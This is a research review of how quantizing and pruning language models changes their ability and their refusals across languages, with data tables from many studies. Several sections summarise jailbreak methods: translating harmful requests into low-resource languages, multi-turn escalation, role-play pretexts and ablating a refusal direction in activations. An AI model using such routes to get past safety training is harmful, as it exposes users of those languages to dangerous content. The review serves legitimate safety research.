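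### Perplexity and accuracy at 3 bits

Quantizing small models to 3 bits produces much larger gaps between languages. Thomas (2026), in *Language-Conditional Dequantization*, applied GPTQ with 128 English text samples to Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, which each have about three billion weights. Thomas measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. The table gives the 3-bit build's perplexity divided by the baseline's.

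| Language | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.35 | 1.39 |
| Spanish | 1.60 | 1.66 |
| French | 1.64 | 1.71 |
| Russian | 2.12 | 2.39 |
| Chinese | 2.39 | 2.89 |
| Hindi | 2.73 | 2.14 |
| Japanese | 3.04 | 2.79 |
| Korean | 3.49 | 3.00 |
| Arabic | 4.37 | 3.65 |

In Qwen, Arabic perplexity rose from 8.0 to 34.9. Each figure rests on only 32 text samples, but the two models produce similar rankings.

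Accuracy on GlobalMMLU, a general-knowledge test with about 14,000 four-option questions per language, gives a different picture. These are the results for Qwen:

| Language | Baseline | 3-bit build | Points lost | Share of above-chance accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 64.7% | 41.8% | 22.9 | 58% |
| Japanese | 52.1% | 30.7% | 21.4 | 79% |
| Korean | 50.0% | 28.1% | 21.9 | 88% |

English lost slightly more percentage points than Japanese or Korean, so D is slightly positive for both. But Korean started only 25 points above chance and lost nearly all of that margin. The 3-bit build was almost useless for these questions in Korean, although it could still answer some in English. It was also badly damaged in English, so if it stopped refusing harmful requests, that alone would not suggest that safety is especially fragile.

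### Swahili and Yoruba at 4 bits

Thomas describes all nine of these languages as relatively high-resource. Soualhi (2026), in *The Multilingual Quantization Tax*, included two lower-resource languages, Swahili and Yoruba. Soualhi quantized small versions of Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 to 4 bits using nf4, a format that needs no calibration text. The models answered ten-option questions on academic subjects with their reasoning modes turned off. Random guessing would get 10% right. The table gives accuracy before and after quantization for six of the eight languages.

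| Language | Gemma 4 E2B | Gemma 4 E4B | Qwen 3.5 2B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 57.3 → 52.4 | 65.5 → 61.2 | 50.3 → 44.9 | 66.0 → 66.2 |
| Russian | 51.4 → 44.7 | 58.5 → 52.9 | 23.6 → 7.5 | 61.2 → 62.8 |
| Arabic | 36.9 → 36.2 | 48.6 → 37.2 | 34.7 → 27.2 | 55.4 → 52.7 |
| Hindi | 49.2 → 44.9 | 56.8 → 52.9 | 1.0 → 0.5 | 3.6 → 1.5 |
| Swahili | 35.9 → 30.4 | 49.2 → 42.0 | 11.1 → 1.2 | 29.9 → 23.0 |
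| Yoruba | 13.3 → 14.3 | 23.0 → 18.2 | 16.3 → 5.6 | 3.6 → 2.4 |

Scores well below 10% mean that the model often failed to name any of the options. Soualhi calls this representational collapse, but some of it occurred before quantization. At full precision, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 3.6% on this test in Hindi but 85% on two-option Hindi questions about everyday physical tasks. Its low score on this test was therefore probably due to the answer format, not a lack of Hindi. The fall in Qwen 3.5 2B's Russian score, from 23.6% to 7.5%, may have a similar cause.

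Swahili accuracy starts clearly above chance in the other three models, where it fell by 6.5 points on average, compared with 3.0 for English. The standard error of each score is close to two points, so the extra loss of 3.5 points is suggestive but not conclusive. Yoruba allows a fair comparison only in Gemma 4 E4B, where it lost 4.8 points and English lost 4.3. Those losses were 37% of Yoruba's accuracy above chance and 8% of English's.

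The results also varied with the task. None of the four models lost more than one point on questions about everyday tasks originally written in Swahili. On a version translated into Swahili, Qwen 3.5 4B lost almost 12 points and Gemma 4 E4B lost one. Soualhi infers that Qwen reasons in something closer to English and that quantization disrupts the step from Swahili to that reasoning. The evidence for this is weak, because Qwen scored only 42.7% on the translated version before quantization, below the 50% expected from guessing.

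### Translation in 55 languages

*The Uneven Impact of Post-Training Quantization in Machine Translation* (Marie and Fujita, 2025) tested five models with 1.7 to 70 billion weights on translation between English and 55 other languages or regional varieties. It scored the translations with COMET, a model trained to judge them. COMET scores are comparable only within one language pair, so a ten-point fall in Bengali is not necessarily as bad as one in French.

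At 4 bits, the 32-billion and 70-billion parameter models rarely lost more than a point. Larger differences appeared at 2 bits. In the 2-bit GGUF build of Qwen3-8B, scores for translation from English fell from 85.7 to 83.7 for Japanese, from 78.6 to 72.5 for Polish and from 76.1 to 59.9 for Bengali. Marie and Fujita describe a strong rule that languages with lower starting scores lose more. Zulu is an exception here. It started at 42.0 and lost only 4.3 points, perhaps because the model could barely translate into it before quantization.

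When Llama-3.1-8B translated from Bengali into English, it scored 72.4 at full precision, 63.9 in a 4-bit build and 72.3 in a 2-bit build. The drop at 4 bits is hard to explain as lost knowledge of Bengali, because the more heavily compressed 2-bit build should then have done no better. Refusals could vary as erratically, so a single build is poor evidence of a trend.

*Quantization Effects on Bangla Language Understanding in Large Language Models* (Hossain, Shafin and Al Mumin, 2026) adds little to this question. It tested only Bengali, with no English control, and compared 8-bit builds of three models with full-precision versions. Qwen2.5-7B was nearly unchanged and Llama-3.1-8B lost at most 2.5 points, while GPT-OSS-20B lost up to 57% of its accuracy. But the name of the GPT-OSS build includes "ShiningValiant3", which suggests that it came from a separately fine-tuned model, so the loss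 may have nothing to do with quantization.

### Why some languages lose more

Four explanations recur in this literature: English calibration text, script and tokenization, distance from English, and scarce training text.

The effect of English calibration text is the easiest to test, because researchers can change the text and leave everything else alone. Chimoto, Elhoushi and Bassett (2026), in *Calibrating Beyond English*, tested other calibration text on 4-bit builds in ten languages. For Llama-3.1-8B with AWQ, replacing English text with a multilingual mix lowered average perplexity from 14.88 to 14.64. With GPTQ, the best mix lowered perplexity more, by 3.52, but average accuracy on GlobalMMLU rose only from 48.9% to 50.5%, with a standard error of about one point on each score. Marie and Fujita found that Bengali calibration text raised a 2-bit Llama build's score for translation into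 Bengali from 44.9 to 48.0. The full-precision score was 75.6, so the change recovered about a tenth of the loss.

In *English K_Quantization of LLMs Does Not Disproportionately Diminish Multilingual Performance*, Borgersen and Goodwin (2025) made GGUF builds of Llama-3.3-70B with English, Norwegian or Malayalam sample text and tested them in English and Norwegian. They found no significant differences between the builds. The title is stronger than the experiment can support, because the significance tests compared the sample texts with one another, not the loss in Norwegian with the loss in English.

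Losses are also uneven across languages in builds that use no calibration text, including Soualhi's and a 4-bit build of Aya 23 8B. The Aya build's accuracy in reading comprehension fell from 61.7% to 51.1% in Korean and from 77.0% to 73.8% in English. So although English calibration text contributes to the gap in some builds, it can't be the whole cause.

Tokenization could matter because tokenizers often split words in non-Latin scripts into more pieces. The model then needs more steps to read or write the same sentence, and each step can add error. This would fit the perplexity results, in which the three Latin-script languages lost least. This explanation does not account for why Command R lost so much mathematics in German, or why Swahili, also written in the Latin alphabet, appears to lose more than English. None of these studies compared each language's loss with its number of tokens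 per word, which would test the explanation directly.

Thomas favours typological distance, meaning how much a language differs from English in features such as grammar and word structure. But the most distant languages in that study also use non-Latin scripts, so the results would fit either distance or script as the explanation. The Aya tests include distant languages written in the Latin alphabet, which show no clear pattern. In reading comprehension, the 4-bit version of the 8B model lost 4.1% in Indonesian, 5.7% in Vietnamese and 13.8% in Turkish. Italian, which is much more closely related to English, lost 11.2%, twice as much as Arabic (5.6%).

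There is some evidence that quantization harms languages more when they have less training text. Marchisio and colleagues compared losses in Command R+ with the amount of text per language in mC4, a public web collection, because Cohere had not released its training data. Across nine languages, the amount of text accounted for 24% of the variation in loss at 8 bits and 63% in the ungrouped 4-bit build. But the three languages with the most text, Spanish, German and French, all use Latin script, so the correlation may partly reflect script.

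The total amount of text in a language does not reliably predict its loss. Korean fits this account well, since it has the least mC4 text of the nine languages (26 gigabytes) and had the largest loss in the ungrouped build. But Arabic has about a third as much text as Italian (57 against 162 gigabytes) and lost slightly less in that build, while Japanese has slightly more text than Italian (164 gigabytes) and lost slightly more. Chinese is one of the two main languages of the Qwen models, yet its perplexity rose far more than that of French in Qwen2.5-3B.

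The amount of training text may still matter for a given language. Perplexity rose less in Qwen than in Llama for Chinese, but more in Qwen for Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Korean. This is consistent with extra Chinese training protecting Chinese, although the models also differ in their tokenizers. When Ahia and colleagues used the same amount of training data for each of the four languages they studied, pruning reduced translation quality on frequent sentences at a similar rate in each.

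A better variable may be the margin by which a model prefers its answer to the alternatives, which mattered for the image classifiers. More training text should usually widen that margin, but so could a suitable tokenizer or an easier task. This would explain why a model's scores in the same language can fall sharply on one test and hardly at all on another. It would also mean that a loss of ability in Korean does not by itself predict a loss of refusals in Korean, because the model may prefer refusing by a wide margin even if its margins on mathematics are narrow. These studies did not measure margins by language, so this explanation is a conjecture.

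### The loss a safety claim must exceed

The table below shows the difference-in-differences calculation for results from Marchisio and colleagues and from Soualhi. It includes some of the largest extra losses among scores well above chance, and two cases with no extra loss. All builds are 4-bit, and changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Test | Change in English | Change in other language | D |
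|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ 103B, grouped | General knowledge | −1.3 | Korean: −1.2 | +0.1 |
| Aya 23 8B | General knowledge | −1.2 | Arabic: −1.2 | 0.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | Academic subjects | −4.3 | Arabic: −11.4 | −7.1 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Academic subjects | +0.2 | Swahili: −7.0 | −7.2 |
| Aya 23 8B | Reading comprehension | −3.2 | Korean: −10.6 | −7.4 |
| Command R 35B, grouped | Mathematics | −1.3 | German: −9.4 | −8.1 |
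| Qwen 3.5 4B | Everyday tasks, written in each language | +3.0 | Hindi: −9.0 | −12.0 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | Everyday tasks, translated | +4.9 | Japanese: −11.6 | −16.5 |

On the longer tests, excluding scores that ended near or below chance, ordinary ability at 4 bits fell by up to about 8 points more in another language than in English. Extra losses of 12 and 16.5 points appear on the questions about everyday tasks, but there are only about 100 questions per language, so the 95% interval for each D extends roughly 14 to 17 points on either side. If refusals fell by 5 points more in Korean than in English, the difference would be within the range seen for ordinary ability, while a difference of 20 points would be larger than any in the table. Because that range starts at zero, a smaller extra loss of refusals could still be meaningful if the same build showed no extra loss of ability in that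 language.

In a small model at 3 bits, refusals must fall much further to show that compression weakened them more than general ability. Qwen2.5-3B lost 21 to 23 points of general knowledge in English, Japanese and Korean, so a 20-point fall in its refusal rate would be no larger than its loss of ordinary ability.

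## Refusals in low-resource languages before any compression

How far compression can reduce refusals also depends on how often the model refused beforehand. Most chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests in English, but the same model may refuse fewer than half of them in Swahili or Yoruba, even before compression. That figure depends heavily on the model, the prompts and how researchers count refusals.

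### GPT-4 and ChatGPT in 2023

For *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) used Google Translate to translate 520 harmful English instructions into twelve languages, then sent them to GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. They sorted the replies by hand. The table shows results for English and five of the twelve languages.

| Language | Harmful answer | Refusal | Unclear reply |
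|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0% | 99.0% | 0.0% |
| Bengali | 13.3% | 80.8% | 6.0% |
| Guarani | 16.0% | 18.3% | 65.8% |
| Hmong | 28.9% | 4.6% | 66.5% |
| Scots Gaelic | 43.1% | 45.2% | 11.7% |
| Zulu | 53.1% | 17.1% | 29.8% |

The study's best-known figure, 79%, is the share of instructions for which GPT-4 gave a harmful answer in at least one of the four low-resource languages. The highest rate for a single language was 53%, in Zulu. GPT-4 refused far less often in Hmong than in Scots Gaelic, yet it also gave fewer harmful answers in Hmong, because most of its replies there were unclear. Often it just identified the language or translated the request. A low refusal rate in such a language partly reflects the model's poor command of it.

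*Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts that later studies have reused. Of its 315 English prompts, 15 come from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and 300 are opening lines from conversations in which people tried to make an Anthropic model misbehave. The prompts cover 18 kinds of harm. Native speakers translated each prompt into nine languages, and other native speakers checked a random subset.

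The nine languages fall into three tiers by their share of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. High-resource languages make up more than 1% of the text each, medium-resource languages 0.1% to 1%, and low-resource languages less than 0.1%. Deng and colleagues tested GPT-4 and the version of ChatGPT based on GPT-3.5. They translated the replies into English and had GPT-4 label them safe, unsafe or invalid. The table gives the share of unsafe replies.

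| Language | Tier | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | High | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Italian | High | 2.9% | 2.5% |
| Vietnamese | High | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | Medium | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | Medium | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | Medium | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | Low | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | Low | 7.9% | 6.4% |
| Javanese | Low | 8.6% | 11.4% |

Deng and colleagues conclude that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely as those in high-resource languages to elicit harmful content. For ChatGPT, that result depends on Bengali. The other two low-resource languages, Swahili and Javanese, average 8.3% harmful responses, which is below the medium tier's 11.3%. Studies also define the tiers differently. Yong and colleagues class Bengali as medium-resource and Arabic as high-resource, so results for the same tier may not cover the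 same languages.

The large gap between language tiers on plain requests mostly disappeared when Deng and colleagues added an English instruction designed to defeat safeguards. With that instruction, ChatGPT gave unsafe replies to 72% of prompts in English, 82% in the high-resource tier and 79% in the low-resource tier.

Training in a language can narrow the gap. SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, gave unsafe replies to 4.4% of prompts in Thai and 6.0% in Javanese, but 26.0% in Bengali and 30.5% in Swahili, which its developers had not targeted. Deng and colleagues also fine-tuned ChatGPT on 500 short examples in ten languages, 150 of which concerned unsafe requests. Its average unsafe rate outside English fell from 10.2% to 4.0%, but its accuracy on two general tests was about five points lower than after similar training that included no unsafe requests.

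### Open models tested in 2026

The most detailed recent figures come from Aziz, Hanif and Koto's *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026). They tested three open models on 572 harmful and 500 harmless prompts in each of 23 languages. They used Google Translate for the languages they added to an existing dataset. The table gives the share of harmful prompts each model refused.

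| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 89.5% | 92.7% | 97.9% |
| Japanese | 80.8% | 57.0% | 89.7% |
| Arabic | 82.5% | 79.7% | 93.5% |
| Korean | 77.3% | 50.5% | 88.3% |
| Swahili | 22.9% | 38.6% | 86.2% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 40.2% | 54.9% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 20.8% | 66.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 9.8% | 72.7% |

On average, the three models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in the ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. The differences between models were just as large. Gemma refused nearly four times as many harmful Swahili prompts as Qwen. Llama refused more often in Greek, a medium-resource language (75%), than in Japanese, a high-resource one (57%).

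Refusals of harmless prompts averaged about 10% in the low tier, so the models had not simply stopped following instructions. Qwen was an exception in Yoruba and Amharic, where it had almost no safeguard that responded to harm. It refused 43.5% of harmful prompts and 39.8% of harmless ones in Yoruba, and 4.4% of harmful prompts and 5.4% of harmless ones in Amharic.

*Minionese* tested the same Qwen and Llama models, along with Cohere's Aya Expanse 8B, on 385 harmful prompts in 18 languages, and reports even fewer refusals. Llama refused none of the Yoruba prompts, compared with 20.8% in the study by Aziz and colleagues, and Qwen refused 4% of the Swahili ones, compared with 22.9%. Part of the difference may come from the automatic judges. When Aziz and colleagues checked 600 replies by hand, they counted 127 refusals, while their judge had counted 146. Because the baselines are this uncertain,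 a compressed model can be compared fairly only with its own original, on the same prompts and with the same judge.

### Whether newer commercial models have narrowed the gap

All of those open models date from 2024, and there is less evidence on newer commercial models. Faruna (*LSR*, 2026) tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in January 2026 and found refusal rates of about 90% in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers.

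These figures are weak evidence of a language gap. Each language had only 14 prompts, so one reply shifts a rate by about seven percentage points. The English prompts were blunt requests, while the others presented the request as history, folklore or fiction, which could lower refusals in any language. The scoring program also searched for English phrases such as "I cannot", so it could miss a refusal written in Hausa.

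Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found much lower rates of harmful answers in seven commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3. They used the 47 MultiJail prompts that passed a strict check of translation quality. Only DeepSeek exceeded 10% in any language, with 17.4% in Zulu and 13.0% in Swahili. Every model did best in English, but the differences between languages were not statistically significant.

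This result shows no sign of improvement in Swahili since 2023, when Deng and colleagues reported a rate of 7.9% for ChatGPT on plain requests. Marx and Dunaiski describe it as a steep fall, but they mistakenly compare it with the 83.5% that Deng and colleagues reported for requests with an added instruction to defeat safeguards.

The Zulu results are better evidence that the gap has narrowed. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 53% of Zulu prompts in 2023, about three times DeepSeek's rate. The two models were tested on different prompts, but the 2023 version of GPT-4 had similar rates on both sets in Bengali (13.3% and 12.7%) and Arabic (3.7% and 3.5%). DeepSeek's rate comes from 47 prompts, but the upper end of its 95% interval is still about 28%. The newest commercial model in any of these studies is Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they don't measure the gap in the frontier models of late 2026.

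In conversations that approached a harmful goal over several turns, the gap reversed. Averaged over the models, Marx and Dunaiski obtained harmful results in 73% of English conversations, 62% of Swahili ones and 49% of Zulu ones. The models also gave more irrelevant and garbled replies in Zulu. When native speakers wrote the Zulu messages, the rate of harmful results rose to 62%, so part of the apparent safety in Zulu was due to poor translation.

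### Two explanations for the missing refusals

Safety training does little to teach models to refuse in low-resource languages. Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, reviewed 207 safety studies and found that only 18 meaningfully tested these languages. They also cite accuracies of 49–50% in such languages for reward models, which score replies during reinforcement learning. That is no better than chance when choosing between two replies, so the scores cannot steer a chat model towards refusing.

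Researchers disagree about what goes wrong inside the model. One explanation is that the model is too weak in the language to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Aziz and colleagues attribute this view to Wang and colleagues (2025) and to Verma and Bharadwaj (2025). They argue instead that the model usually detects the harm but fails to act on it.

Applying Arditi and colleagues' method to prompts in the ten high-resource languages gave a direction v along which harmful and harmless prompts differ. Removing v at the right layer cut the refusal rate in those languages to nearly zero in Qwen and to below 15% in Gemma and Llama.

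Second, they scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction:

s(x) = h(x) · v

where h(x) is the activation at the last token of prompt x. They measured separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. A value of 0.5 is chance. Most languages scored above 0.85, including some in which the model rarely refused.

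Third, harmful prompts in low-resource languages still tended to score above harmless ones, but below harmful prompts in high-resource languages. If a model refuses only above a certain score, many of the low-resource prompts would score too low to trigger a refusal.

Finally, they added v to the activations, which restored many refusals. The low tier needed a larger amount than the high tier. They then built a classifier that added v when a prompt looked harmful and removed it otherwise. They set the classifier's threshold using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each target language. Refusals of harmful prompts in the low tier rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%.

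The last step is good evidence that the refusal mechanism still works in these languages. It is weaker evidence that the model had detected the harm, because Arditi and colleagues found that adding such a direction makes a model refuse harmless requests too. The classifier determined which prompts received the intervention. The intervention also didn't always work. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 83.6% of harmful prompts for Qwen, but Qwen still failed to refuse most of those it flagged.

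### An apparently opposite result

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, used nearly the same method and found almost no trace of the English signal in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They studied models with 7 to 8 billion weights from the Mistral, Llama and Qwen families. Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful questions and wrote a second version of each that suited the local culture.

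For each language L they computed the difference r_L between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts. They then measured how much of the English difference r_en it contained:

retained share = (r_en · r_L) / (r_en · r_en)

At layer 16, this share was below 10% in every case except Swahili in Llama, where it was 27%. The local versions of the prompts gave similar results to the literal translations. The share was negative in several cases, such as Amharic in Llama (−7.4%).

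Oppong and colleagues' refusal direction and Aziz and colleagues' harmfulness direction are essentially the same thing, the difference between harmful and harmless prompts, but the two groups used different metrics for it. The retained share compares the size of this signal with its size in English, while AUC reflects its size relative to the ordinary variation between prompts. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts differ by 10 units on average in English and by 1.5 in Hausa, and that scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1. Hausa would retain only 15% of the English signal but still have an AUC of 0.86.

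The negative shares are harder to reconcile with good separation, because they mean harmful prompts scored lower than harmless ones on average. Differences in method may explain them. Aziz and colleagues pooled ten languages to find their direction and used layer 10 in Llama, where removing it had the most effect. Their harmful and harmless prompts also came from different datasets, so some of the separation they found could reflect topic or style.

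*Minionese* tests this more strictly. It makes each harmless prompt by replacing the harmful phrase in a harmful one, which leaves fewer incidental differences for a classifier to detect. Classifiers trained on the models' activations still separated the pairs well in languages such as Hindi and Swahili (AUC of at least 0.85), even where the models seldom refused. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifiers performed close to chance in the later layers.

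Each explanation probably fits some languages. In Swahili the models often register harm but too weakly to trigger a refusal, while in Yoruba and Zulu they may barely register it. Oppong and colleagues themselves suggest that models encode harmful concepts without connecting them to refusal, so the two groups' views are closer than their titles imply. Their evidence is correlational, and they warn that splitting Amharic words into many tokens may distort the measurements.

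### How many refusals compression can remove

Qwen's refusal rate in Amharic is 4.4% before compression, so it can fall by at most 4.4 points. This floor effect could make Amharic look more robust to compression than English.

Languages in the middle of the range could instead lose more points than English, because they have more borderline requests. The table illustrates this with the starting rates for Llama-3.1-8B. It assumes that the model refuses when a prompt's score exceeds a fixed threshold, that scores in each language follow a bell curve, and that compression lowers every score by 0.3 standard deviations, an invented figure.

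| Language | Refusals before | Refusals after | Points lost | Fall in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.7% | 87.6% | 5.1 | 0.59 |
| Arabic | 79.7% | 70.2% | 9.5 | 0.51 |
| Korean | 50.5% | 38.7% | 11.8 | 0.48 |
| Swahili | 38.6% | 27.8% | 10.8 | 0.49 |
| Amharic | 9.8% | 5.6% | 4.2 | 0.61 |

Korean loses more than twice as many points as English, even though the damage is the same in every language. People who use the model in Korean would be less protected, but the extra loss would not show that compression harms Korean more. Measuring the losses in log-odds comes closer to showing that the damage is equal.

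Some evidence suggests that small changes in wording can weaken refusals in these languages. In *Minionese*, such changes raised the share of harmful Korean prompts that Aya Expanse failed to refuse from 14% to 51%. For harmful Hindi prompts given to Llama, the share rose from 15% to 48%.

However, rounding errors do not necessarily push every score down. If compression instead added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, English refusals in this example would fall from 92.7% to 90.3%, Korean refusals would stay near 50%, and Amharic refusals would rise from 9.8% to 12.4%. Replies to individual Korean prompts would change in both directions, and these changes would largely cancel out. A refusal rate can therefore stay stable even when many replies change, and it can rise in a weakly protected language without the model becoming better at recognising harm.

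Before compression, Qwen2.5-7B's refusal rates in Arabic and Korean and Gemma-2-9B's in Swahili are within 13 points of each model's English rate. That is close enough for a fairly clear test of whether compression weakens safeguards in languages other than English first. This is much harder to test in small open models for Amharic and Yoruba, whose speakers have the least protection even before compression.

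## Pruned chat models compared with quantized ones

Pruning did far more damage than quantization in the 2019 image experiments, but the pruned networks had lost up to 90% of their weights, while the quantized ones were stored in 8 or 16 bits. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong, Duan and colleagues, 2024) made a fairer comparison by halving the size of language models with each method separately. It used three models with 13 billion weights each: Llama-2, its chat version, and Vicuna, a chat model built on the first Llama.

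They quantized each model to 8 bits with AWQ or GPTQ and pruned each to 50% sparsity by three methods: magnitude pruning, Wanda and SparseGPT. Wanda, an activation-aware rule, gives each weight the score

Sᵢⱼ = |Wᵢⱼ| · ‖Xⱼ‖

where ‖Xⱼ‖ is the overall strength, in a sample text, of the input that the weight Wᵢⱼ multiplies. It removes the weights with the lowest scores. SparseGPT also adjusts the remaining weights to offset the error. All three methods zeroed two of every four neighbouring weights, a pattern that some chips can process faster. Unlike the image networks, the pruned models had no further training.

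### Trust scores at half the original size

Hong and colleagues measured general knowledge and eight dimensions of what they call trustworthiness, each scored from 0 to 100 (higher is better). The table gives the change in points for Llama-2 13B Chat.

| Dimension | AWQ, 8-bit | GPTQ, 8-bit | Magnitude | SparseGPT | Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.0 | 0.0 | −19.2 | −13.3 | −17.9 |
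| Robustness to adversarial wording | 0.0 | −0.3 | +9.0 | +3.1 | +2.4 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar styles and facts | 0.0 | +0.7 | −7.5 | −7.9 | −14.3 |
| Robustness to misleading examples | −0.1 | +0.8 | −14.3 | −16.8 | −16.4 |
| Ethics (recognising immoral actions) | −0.8 | −0.4 | −40.2 | −14.8 | −31.8 |
| Fairness | −0.2 | +2.6 | −2.7 | +1.4 | +6.2 |
| Avoiding toxic text | +0.2 | +0.1 | −31.6 | −10.2 | −31.7 |
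| Privacy | +0.6 | −0.1 | −6.3 | −7.2 | −14.7 |
| Rejecting stereotypes | 0.0 | 0.0 | −22.3 | −10.6 | −5.0 |

The 8-bit builds were almost indistinguishable from the original, while the pruned ones did much worse on most dimensions. Pruning the 13B model was a poor way to get a smaller one, because the separately trained Llama-2 7B Chat, which is about the same size as the compressed models, lost only 6.4 points on knowledge and 1.1 points on toxicity relative to the 13B model.

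These results give limited support to the idea that pruning damages safety selectively. With magnitude pruning and Wanda, the toxicity score worsened by more points than the general knowledge score, but with SparseGPT it worsened by fewer. In Vicuna, all three pruning methods improved the toxicity score by 9 to 12 points, while the general knowledge score fell by 15 to 22.

None of the eight dimensions directly measures how often a model refuses harmful requests. Hong and colleagues report "refusals", but they count any reply outside the expected set of answers as a refusal, including replies from a model that did not understand the question.

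### Four bits and three

When quantized to 4 bits, Llama-2 13B Chat scored no more than five points below the original on any dimension. Its ethics score rose from 54.1 to 62.8 with AWQ and to 76.3 with GPTQ. Part of the GPTQ gain came from scenarios in which someone tries to disguise an immoral action, where the quantized model made fewer mistakes and gave fewer unusable replies. But with GPTQ, the scores for ethics, fairness and misleading examples could vary by more than five points depending on which calibration text the researchers sampled.

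The two methods diverged at 3 bits. With AWQ, scores fell by about three points on general knowledge and at most five on most trust dimensions, but by about ten on fairness. With GPTQ, they fell by about eight points on general knowledge, 30 on unfamiliar styles and facts, and 50 on toxicity. A separate chart of 3-bit results in the same paper shows almost no change in the toxicity score and a 37- to 40-point fall in privacy, so it is unclear which dimension fell most.

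Hong and colleagues trace the toxicity loss to a fall in refusals. Llama-2 Chat had a standing instruction to avoid toxic content, but the 3-bit GPTQ build answered about 80% of the toxicity prompts, compared with 10–60% for the less compressed versions. It also became bad at following instructions in general. Its score on MT-Bench, which rates multi-turn conversation from 1 to 10, fell from 7.00 to 2.89, while the 3-bit AWQ build scored 6.42. Refusals in the GPTQ build therefore fell far more than factual knowledge, but the ability to follow instructions fell with them, which is evidence against the claim that compression selectively weakened that build's refusals.

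### Toxic text and biased choices

A model can have a low toxicity rate and still be unsafe. In *Beyond Perplexity*, Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024) distinguished degeneration harm, which is toxic or biased text that the model writes, from representational harm, which is bias in the choices it makes. An example of representational harm is when a question does not say which of two people did something and the model picks the one who fits a stereotype. The researchers tested the 7B and 13B versions of Llama-2 and of Tülu-2, which is Llama-2 fine-tuned to follow instructions. They compressed these models with four pruning methods at 10–60% sparsity and three quantization methods at 8 or 4 bits.

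Heavy magnitude pruning reduced measured toxicity almost to zero because the models stopped writing recognisable English and the automatic classifiers scored the gibberish as harmless. Representational harm mostly stayed the same or rose as sparsity increased. Quantization largely preserved both kinds of bias along with general performance. Performance fell in at least one case, though, where a 4-bit AWQ build of Tülu-2 7B scored 3.43 on MT-Bench, down from 5.93 and below the 4.12 of a version pruned to 50% with SparseGPT.

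Bias also changed differently across groups, which the averages don't show. In the 8-bit build of Llama-2 13B, age bias rose by 9.4 points on one test, while bias relating to combinations of race and gender fell by 1.2. In the 4-bit AWQ build, the changes were +10.6 and −1.5 points. Xu and colleagues found no rule that predicted which groups would be affected.

They also compared perplexity on African American English and on standard English. Compression raised perplexity on both, and the gap between them did not narrow. Even with half its weights removed, Llama-2 13B predicted standard English better than the uncompressed model predicted African American English. The gap existed before compression, so it is weak evidence about whether compression harms the less common dialect more.

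### When light pruning raises refusals

Hasan, Rugina and Wang (2024), in *Pruning for Protection*, reported that pruning can instead make a chat model refuse more. They used Wanda to prune 7B versions of Llama-2 Chat, Vicuna and Mistral Instruct, but only in the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. They wrote 225 harmful tasks and put each into ten jailbreak prompts, which use pretexts such as role-play to get around safeguards.

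At 20% sparsity, Llama-2 Chat refused these prompts more often, by an average of 8.5% across five categories of harm. At 30%, it refused less often than the unpruned model. Vicuna improved moderately, and Mistral, which started with the weakest safeguards, hardly changed. The judge counted irrelevant and inadequate answers as successful jailbreaks, so gibberish cannot explain the gain.

Other tests in the paper add little support. When Hasan and colleagues put requests from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, into the same jailbreak prompts, Llama-2 refused 5,699 of 5,720 before pruning and 5,706 at 20% sparsity. An automated attack succeeded on four of ten requests against the unpruned model, none at 30% sparsity, and four again at 40%. They report a p-value of 0.03 for the drop at 30%, but an exact test, which is better suited to such small numbers, gives about 0.09.

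The gain in refusals on the main set is still evidence against the claim that light pruning weakens refusals first. At 20% sparsity, accuracy fell from 19.7% to 18.2% on school mathematics and from 48.3% to 47.5% on general knowledge, while refusals rose. Hasan and colleagues suggest that pruning makes the model less distracted by the pretext. In the pruned models, tokens in the harmful task directed more of their attention to one another and less to the rest of the prompt, and this effect also peaked at 20%. A simpler possibility is that a slightly damaged model is worse at playing an elaborate role. The benchmarks included no harmless requests that sound dangerous, so they could not have detected a rise in over-refusal.

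The three 2024 studies are consistent because they pruned very different amounts. Attention layers hold about a third of Llama-2 7B's weights, so removing 20% of those weights removes only about 6% of the model. Hong and colleagues removed half of the weights throughout their models, well past the point where Hasan and colleagues saw refusals begin to fall. The studies also measured different outcomes, and a model can resist role-play better and still write more toxic text when asked directly.

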